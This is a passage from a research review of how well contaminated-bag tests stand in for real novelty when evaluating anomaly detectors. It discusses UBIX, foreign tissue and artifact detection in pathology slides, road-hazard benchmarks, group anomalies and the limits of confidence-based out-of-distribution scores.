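The main danger is that UBIX may leave out the slice that shows the disease. Under the maximum rule, losing the only diseased slice can turn a correct positive into a false negative. De Vente and colleagues think this is less likely with their ordered measure, because difficult slices usually fall between neighbouring stages. That argument holds for familiar diseases, but a lesion of a kind the model has never encountered could produce wildly different grades, as an artifact does. When they inspected the most uncertain 1% of Topcon slices, more than half contained an imaging artifact, but a sizeable share may not have. They recommend alerting the user if UBIX leaves out relevant structures.

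UBIX can also miss foreign material that the networks classify confidently. In the journal version, de Vente, van Ginneken and colleagues (2024) suggest applying UBIX to microscope slides, and note that other researchers found small regions of colon in a set of prostate training slides. But if all five networks confidently mistake a bladder patch for prostate cancer, UBIX won't reduce the patch's influence. Stray tissue in the training data could make this problem worse by teaching the networks to treat such tissue as normal.

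With a method like UBIX, flat confidence across a ratio sweep can have two explanations. UBIX may have removed every foreign instance, or the model may have failed to detect them and they happened not to affect its answer. Recording how many instances UBIX suppressed in each bag would distinguish the two cases, and that count could also trigger an alarm.

### Finding stray tissue before the diagnosis

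Most recent quality-control research looks for blur, folds, bubbles and ink, which are easier to define than tissue from the wrong patient. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) argues that slide models have no way to signal that such patches have entered a bag. That fairly describes ordinary classifiers, but evidential models and novelty detectors try to provide such a signal. The paper also warns that test collections are often too small for the second decimal place of a reported score to be meaningful.

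*The APL Doesn't Fall Far From The Tree* (Agasi, Gourley and colleagues, 2026) groups unusual patches into typical artifact patterns without manual labels. On slides from one centre, the method beat two earlier tools at finding blur, dark spots, slide edges and pen marks, but it did poorly on folds and blood. The weakness on blood matters because blood caused the false clots in the placenta experiment.

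Whether a detector flags tissue as foreign also depends on what its makers counted as clean. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) traces many false alarms to an early processing step that was supposed to discard only empty glass but also discarded normal tissue with a lot of clear space. The detector therefore never learned that such tissue was normal and later flagged it. A different method for finding tissue cut false alarms on clean slides more than sixfold, with no loss of sensitivity.

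Irmakci and colleagues doubt that a separate screening model would solve the problem. They think it would have to recognize every tissue with every disease, as well as rare forms of the disease under study, and a model that good would make the specialized one unnecessary. The first requirement seems too strong, because a novelty detector can flag tissue without identifying it. The second is harder to avoid. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), researchers deliberately left dying cells out of the training data for a mouse-liver model, and their detector then flagged such cells as foreign. Flagging them is useful in a drug-safety study, but a filter that automatically deleted everything foreign would have deleted the damage the researchers were looking for.

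Information from outside the patch can help separate contamination from rare disease. *CountPath* (2025) automatically counts the tissue pieces on a slide, so a laboratory can compare the count with the number of pieces it received. At one laboratory, staff spent four to five hours counting pieces on 1,500 to 1,600 slides. An extra piece may be a floater, but a specimen that broke during processing also raises the count. Researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere tried image search, according to LabMedica's *Digital pathology solution resolves the tissue floater conundrum*. They made a slide with two floaters and searched for the original tumours in a collection of 2,325 slides. If appearance doesn't show where a suspicious fragment came from, a laboratory can compare its DNA with the patient's, as *STR typing from punched FFPE tissues* describes for suspected contamination.

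## How far does synthetic contamination stand in for real novelty?

Real contamination is rare and almost never comes with a clean copy of the same bag for comparison. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues note that lymphoma turns up in 1.6% of sentinel lymph node biopsies for breast cancer, which sample the nodes a tumour would reach first. At that rate, a laboratory would need about 1,600 biopsies to find 26 lymphoma slides, the number in their test set. Researchers working on self-driving cars also have few real examples of strange objects on roads. *ClimaOoD* (2025) describes an existing collection of 468 images as too small for robust evaluation.

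Small collections give imprecise estimates of detection rates. If an alarm catches 24 of 27 contaminated slides, its true detection rate could plausibly lie between 71% and 98%. If it catches the same share of 1,000 artificial bags, the range narrows to 87–91%, and those bags take almost no effort to make.

With synthetic contamination, the tester knows which instances are foreign and can choose how many there are. Most importantly, the tester can compare a bag with its own clean version, so a change in confidence must come from the swap. With a slide from an archive, the change could instead come from the stain, the scanner or the patient.

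For these reasons, the test is good at showing how a model responds to one kind of foreign material at a known share. That response may not carry over to the foreign material found in real use, for at least six reasons.

### Material that gives itself away

Foreign images can be easy to spot for reasons that have little to do with their content. A shirt fills more of the frame than a pen stroke, so total brightness alone would separate many clothing images from digits. Resizing, texture and scanner differences can also make foreign images easy to spot.

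Road scenes offer good evidence because researchers have both pasted objects into street photographs and recorded real hazards. A network labels every pixel and a detector scores how anomalous each pixel looks, so a street photograph with one strange object in it is a little like a mixed bag. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, warn that pasting leaves telltale edges, mismatched lighting and odd orientations, which make the task trivial.

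*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) came close to testing this by accident. For one of its test sets, the team pastes objects from the web into street photographs and changes the objects every three months. Between March and June 2019 they also improved the pasting by adding motion blur, depth blur and glow. All five detectors that work on the network's internal features got worse. The best of them, which estimates how likely the features are under the training data, fell from 78.9 to 41.9 in average precision. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, averaged over many thresholds, and random guessing would score about 3. The six other detectors stayed level or improved.

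The objects changed along with the pasting, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the pasting. But harder objects should have hurt the other six detectors too. The feature-based detectors had probably been responding partly to the pasting.

One remedy is to build the foreign object into the scene. Hendrycks and colleagues placed 250 three-dimensional models, including whales and pirate ships, in a driving simulator and rendered the scenes again so that light fell on the objects correctly. They concede that the objects' size and location may still be unnatural.

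Bags of digits have no pasted edges, so an easier check is to run a very simple detector, such as one that measures only brightness. If it separates contaminated bags from clean ones as well as the model's confidence does, the sweep over contamination ratios is weak evidence that the model recognizes unfamiliar content.

### Pasted objects and real hazards

Blum and colleagues also tested the same detectors on photographs of real hazards, which were small objects left on the road. The table gives AP for some of their methods and for newer ones that Yan and Elger (2026) compared in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*.

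| Comparison | Method | Pasted objects | Real hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Feature density | 62.1 | 4.3 |
| 2019 | Bayesian network | 48.7 | 9.8 |
| 2019 | Extra class for unknown objects | 45.0 | 10.3 |
| 2019 | Dirichlet network | 31.3 | 34.3 |
| 2019 | Softmax confidence | 12.9 | 1.8 |
| 2026 | Mask2Anomaly | 95.2 | 69.4 |
| 2026 | PEBAL | 92.1 | 58.8 |
| 2026 | RbA-OE | 75.5 | 70.8 |
| 2026 | Yan and Elger's detector | 65.4 | 75.0 |
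| 2026 | Softmax confidence | 14.2 | 6.0 |

The methods' ranking on pasted objects only partly matched their ranking on real hazards. The rank correlation between the two was 0.65 across all 11 methods from 2019 and 0.66 for 13 methods in the 2026 comparison, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The weakest methods were mostly weak on both kinds of image, so pasted objects were useful for weeding out bad detectors but poor for identifying the best one. The winner on pasted objects in 2019 came fifth on real hazards, and the winner on real hazards in 2026 came eighth on pasted objects.

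How the methods rank also depends on the measure. The Dirichlet network, adapted from Malinin and Gales's method, had by far the best average precision on real hazards in 2019. But when set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, it also flagged 47% of the ordinary ones, compared with 22% for the network with an extra class.

Training may explain some of the change in rankings. Six of the methods in the 2026 comparison learned from artificial anomalies, usually made by pasting objects into street scenes. They took the first six places on pasted objects, but came second, third, fourth, fifth, eighth and ninth on real hazards. Yan and Elger likewise attribute these methods' success on pasted objects to the images being synthetic. Their own detector, which uses no such training, looks for gaps in the road surface and checks each one with a model that compares images with text.

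The two test sets differ in more than realism, though. The real hazards are tiny, and the photographs show car parks and industrial streets that look unlike the training scenes. Some detectors raised false alarms on that unfamiliar background. Published scores for the same detector can also differ a lot. Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 69.4 on real hazards in Yan and Elger's comparison, but apparently only 46.0 in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026).

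A detector can perform nearly as well on real anomalies as on pasted ones. The detector in *OoDDINO* (2025) reached an AP of 95.3 on pasted objects and 93.1 on real hazards. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a simple score, the network's largest raw output, ranked first in their simulator and on real photographs. Lower-ranked methods were less consistent. A dropout method, for example, had an AUROC of 0.70 in the simulator and 0.91 on the photographs.

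### Scraps are not random samples

A stray piece of tissue comes from one patient and one organ, whereas the foreign instances in a sweep are usually drawn independently from a large pool. This difference changes the results even for a model that ignores position.

Inserting foreign patches at random can make an alarm look better or worse than it would be in practice. Suppose a model reacts strongly to three of ten foreign tissues and ignores the other seven. If a tester inserts ten patches, each from a randomly chosen tissue, 97% of bags contain at least one patch that the model reacts to. If all ten patches come from a single scrap, only 30% of bags do. An alarm that goes off at one such patch would therefore look far better in the sweep than in practice. An alarm that needs five would look worse, since it would catch 15% of the mixed bags and 30% of those with a scrap.

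The position of foreign patches also matters for models that smooth attention across neighbouring patches. If a model averages each patch's attention score with those of its four neighbours, an isolated foreign patch keeps only a fifth of any excess score, while a patch in the middle of a foreign region keeps all of it.

Real foreign objects also vary widely in size. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) reports anomalies of 122 to 883,319 pixels in one collection of road images, where they make up 13.8% of all pixels. In Blum and colleagues' real hazard photographs, the share is only 0.23%, which is far below the lowest ratio in a test that uses evenly spaced ratios from 0.1 to 1.

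A tester can fix most of this by inserting one connected block from one foreign slide, with a different donor slide for each bag. The tester still knows the foreign share and can still compare the result with the clean bag.

### Novelty that has no ratio

A new staining recipe changes every patch on a slide a little. Strictly speaking, the ratio of foreign patches, r, is then 1, but the slide is very different from one made wholly of prostate tissue.

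Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches whose novelty scores have a standard deviation of 1. Raising every score by 0.1 raises the slide's average by 0.1, and so does raising 2% of the scores by 5. If patches have a correlation of 0.01, an alarm on the average catches about 26% of either kind of slide at a 5% false-alarm rate. An alarm on the highest score, assuming independent patches, catches nearly all slides of the second kind but only 8% of the first. That alarm would perform very well in a ratio sweep with strongly foreign patches, but it would usually miss a change of stain that raises every score slightly.

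Disease can behave the same way. On the lymphoma slides of Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues, the novelty scores of single patches overlapped with those of familiar patches, and the slides stood out only after their patch scores were averaged.

Tests can vary the strength of the contamination as well as its share, for example by altering 10%, 50% or 100% of the patches at each of three strengths. Liu and Ji's noise tests varied only the strength. An alarm may not always be the right response, however. Li and colleagues point out that for mild changes, such as images from another hospital, many users would prefer a model that handles them to one that refuses. Designers make networks insensitive to such changes, which makes it harder to use the same networks to detect them.

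### A strange bag of familiar instances

If a bag holds ten ordinary 3s from MNIST, a detector that scores images one at a time finds nothing unusual. But if training bags contain random digits, a bag with ten images of the same digit should occur only about once in a billion bags.

Statisticians call such a case a group anomaly. Ting, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Isolation Distributional Kernel*, mention the bags of multiple instance learning as one setting where it can arise. Their approach starts with a kernel κ(x, y), a number that is high when two instances are similar. The similarity of two bags S and T is the average over all pairs:

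K(S, T) = (1 / |S||T|) Σ κ(x, y), for every x in S and y in T

To follow the calculation by hand, let κ be 1 if two images show the same digit and 0 otherwise. Let T be a very large collection in which all ten digits are equally common. A standard measure of the squared distance between a bag and that collection is

D = K(S, S) − 2K(S, T) + K(T, T)

The last two terms are −0.2 and 0.1 for every bag, since any image matches a tenth of the collection. For ten 3s, every pair matches, so K(S, S) is 1 and D is 0.9. For ten random digits, K(S, S) averages 0.19 because each image matches itself and about a tenth of the others, so D averages 0.09. If half the images are 3s and the rest are random, D averages 0.27.

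The measure misses bags that are unusually even. A bag with each digit exactly once has a distance of zero, so it looks perfectly typical, although only 0.04% of random bags are like this.

Ting and colleagues use a kernel that adapts to the data. They repeatedly pick a few points at random and draw a sphere around each one that reaches to its nearest neighbour among the picked points. Two instances are similar if they often land in the same sphere. Spheres are larger where data are sparse, so two instances a given distance apart are more similar there than in a dense region. The method then maps each bag to a single point in a new space, where an ordinary outlier detector can look for unusual points. The computation grows in proportion to the number of instances, whereas comparing all pairs grows with the square of that number.

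A bag of 3s contains nothing foreign, so no value of r describes it. But a tester can build a similar sweep with familiar digits by gradually raising the share of one digit. The model's answer, "negative", remains correct for ten 3s, so some users won't mind if there is no alarm. A pathologist might want one for a slide that has only familiar cell types, but in proportions that no training slide had.

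### Familiar content in the foreign set

Everything from the foreign collection counts as foreign in a contaminated-bag test, but the collection may contain things the model knows.

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked the collections that researchers use as foreign data for ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched 400 random images from each collection for objects from those classes.

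| "Foreign" collection | Images with familiar objects |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps come from the categories themselves, like hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. Others are accidental, such as a zebra in a set of striped textures.

Good detectors can be marked wrong when foreign images also contain familiar objects. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network recognized oranges in the background with high confidence, which counted as a mistake. A weaker network wrongly guessed a squirrel monkey with low confidence and got credit for spotting a foreign image. On the Species dataset, even a perfect detector would seem to accept about 54% of foreign images when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Cleaning the dataset lowered the measured error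 by 33 percentage points for a distance-based detector and by 26 for softmax confidence, so it also changed the gap between the two methods.

In a mixed bag, familiar content lowers the real dose. If a share q of the foreign collection is familiar, the effective ratio is

r_eff = r(1 − q)

With q = 0.6, a bag labelled 10% foreign is really 4% foreign. This could easily happen with tissue, since most organs contain fat, blood vessels and connective tissue. A familiar object could even be the one that makes a bag positive.

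Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that only inspection by hand can produce a clean and difficult set, because automatic filtering would need a detector that already solves the problem. They inspected every image in their own set, NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses NINCO alongside ImageNet-OOD, another hand-picked set with 31,807 images. A tester with less time could inspect a few hundred foreign instances, estimate q and correct the ratios.

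### The next foreign source

The ranking of slide detectors depends on where the foreign slides come from, as it did for the digit detectors of Le Bescond and colleagues. In the patch-based comparison by Kahya and colleagues, a network trained on examples of foreign slides had an AUROC of 0.91 on slides with a different type of stain, but 0.69 on one set of pancreatic cancers. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from each familiar class, scored 0.55 and 0.84 on the same two sets. A laboratory that chose between them using only the slides with the different stain would have picked the worse detector for the pancreatic cancers.

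Li and colleagues found that detection varies between foreign sets partly because different features separate each set from the familiar images. When they kept only the features that best separated a given foreign set, Mahalanobis detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one set made detection worse on others.

They also give a small example that can be worked out exactly. Familiar data come from a normal distribution around 0 and foreign data from one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that knows the familiar distribution perfectly flags numbers far from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. One that wrongly places the familiar data far to the left flags large numbers and has an AUROC of 0.92. If the next foreign source lies around −2 instead, the first detector still scores 0.86, but the second scores 0.08. Tuning on a single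 foreign source therefore favors detectors that are wrong about the familiar data in a way that happens to suit that source.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that most detectors of foreign data rest on a misconception. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. A detector should judge whether an input came from a different source than the training data.
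2. Detectors built on a classifier judge something else, either how far the input's features are from the training features or how uncertain its label is.
3. Foreign and familiar inputs can have the same features, because training rewards only features that separate the familiar classes.
4. Familiar inputs can have uncertain labels, and foreign inputs can get certain ones.
5. The usual remedies leave the detector judging the same thing as before.

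They conclude that some errors will remain however much anyone refines the score.

The third premise has strong support. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54 because the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. They also trained a linear classifier to separate foreign from familiar features using the true labels. Even with features from a very large pretrained model, it fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on the hardest foreign set. They call this error irreducible, which is a bit too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

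The test of the fourth premise used familiar photographs that show several objects, so more than one label fits each. Uncertainty scores separated these from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

The evidence on the fifth premise, which covers many remedies, is more mixed. Training on foreign examples improved detection on most of the paper's tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Adding an "unknown" class helped when the new objects resembled the training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class, the classifier recognized bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters. Uncertainty about the model itself should shrink as training data grow, yet in the paper's experiment, more familiar data made this uncertainty less useful for detecting foreign images.

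The premises show that these scores can't be reliable for every kind of foreign input. The scores could still be useful, because a score can track foreignness well without measuring it directly. It's also hard to say how a model would estimate the probability that an input came from elsewhere, since that depends on which inputs could come from elsewhere, and nobody can list those in advance.

Part of the argument does not apply to a ratio sweep, because the tester knows the other source. Whether a bag received clothing has a definite answer, and the sweep measures how closely the model's confidence follows it. Comparing each bag with its clean version also makes the fourth premise much less of a problem, since an ambiguous bag was ambiguous before the swap. The difficulty returns when an operator has to set one threshold for all bags and has no clean versions for comparison.

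The argument counts against generalizing from the sweep. If a model's confidence falls because shoes happen to lack the features of a 9, the result is specific to shoes. The argument is also a reason to add two tests. Liu and Ji trained their digit models on only 500 bags, so a tester could repeat the sweep with 5,000 to see if the response fades. The tester could also train a linear classifier to separate clean from contaminated pooled lists at each ratio. If that classifier fails, pooling or the encoder has probably lost the information, and a better confidence score is unlikely to help much. If it succeeds, the confidence score is at fault.

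### Designs closer to real novelty

Holding out a class is probably the best single improvement for digit bags. The tester removes every 4 from the training data and then inserts 4s as the foreign instances. They have the same format, brightness and pen strokes as the other digits, so only their content is new. Because 4s resemble 9s, the test might produce confident false positives, the most important failure. Hendrycks and colleagues did something similar with real street photographs, removing all training images with motorcycles, trains or bicycles and keeping 810 such images for testing. However, the tester examines a model trained without 4s and has to assume that the model in actual use behaves similarly.

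For slides, the closest equivalent is an unfamiliar condition in a familiar organ. Kahya and colleagues tested this with benign lung conditions that can mimic cancer. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.82 for the best of the five other detectors they list. But the benign slides came from a different consortium than the familiar ones, so differences in slide preparation may have made them easier to detect.

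When a test uses several foreign sources, some near and some far, the tester should report the worst result alongside the average. The worst of several results tends to be too low by chance. If five sources all have a true AUROC of 0.90 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest will average about 0.88. Testing more bags per source reduces this bias. On slides, the tester should add each source as a connected block from a single donor, at sizes that match real scraps.

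Keeping some sources of foreign data secret guards against tuning detectors to the benchmark. Blum and colleagues explain that if everyone has both the familiar and the foreign data, a benchmark can't show whether a detector works generally or has only learned to tell those two collections apart. So they published only a small validation set and ran other people's detectors on hidden images, including each new batch of web objects. Their real hazards were a further check, because a detector that responds only to pasting should fail on them.

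Even a small set of naturally contaminated bags can show whether the results of a ratio sweep on artificial bags carry over to real contamination. The tester also needs clean bags from the same laboratory and scanner, and somebody has to mark the foreign regions so that the tester can estimate the ratio r for each contaminated bag. The tester can then use the detection rates from the artificial bags to predict how many of the real ones the alarm should catch, and compare that with the number it does catch. If the sweep predicts 24 out of 27 and the alarm catches 10, the artificial bags were too easy to stand in for real ones.
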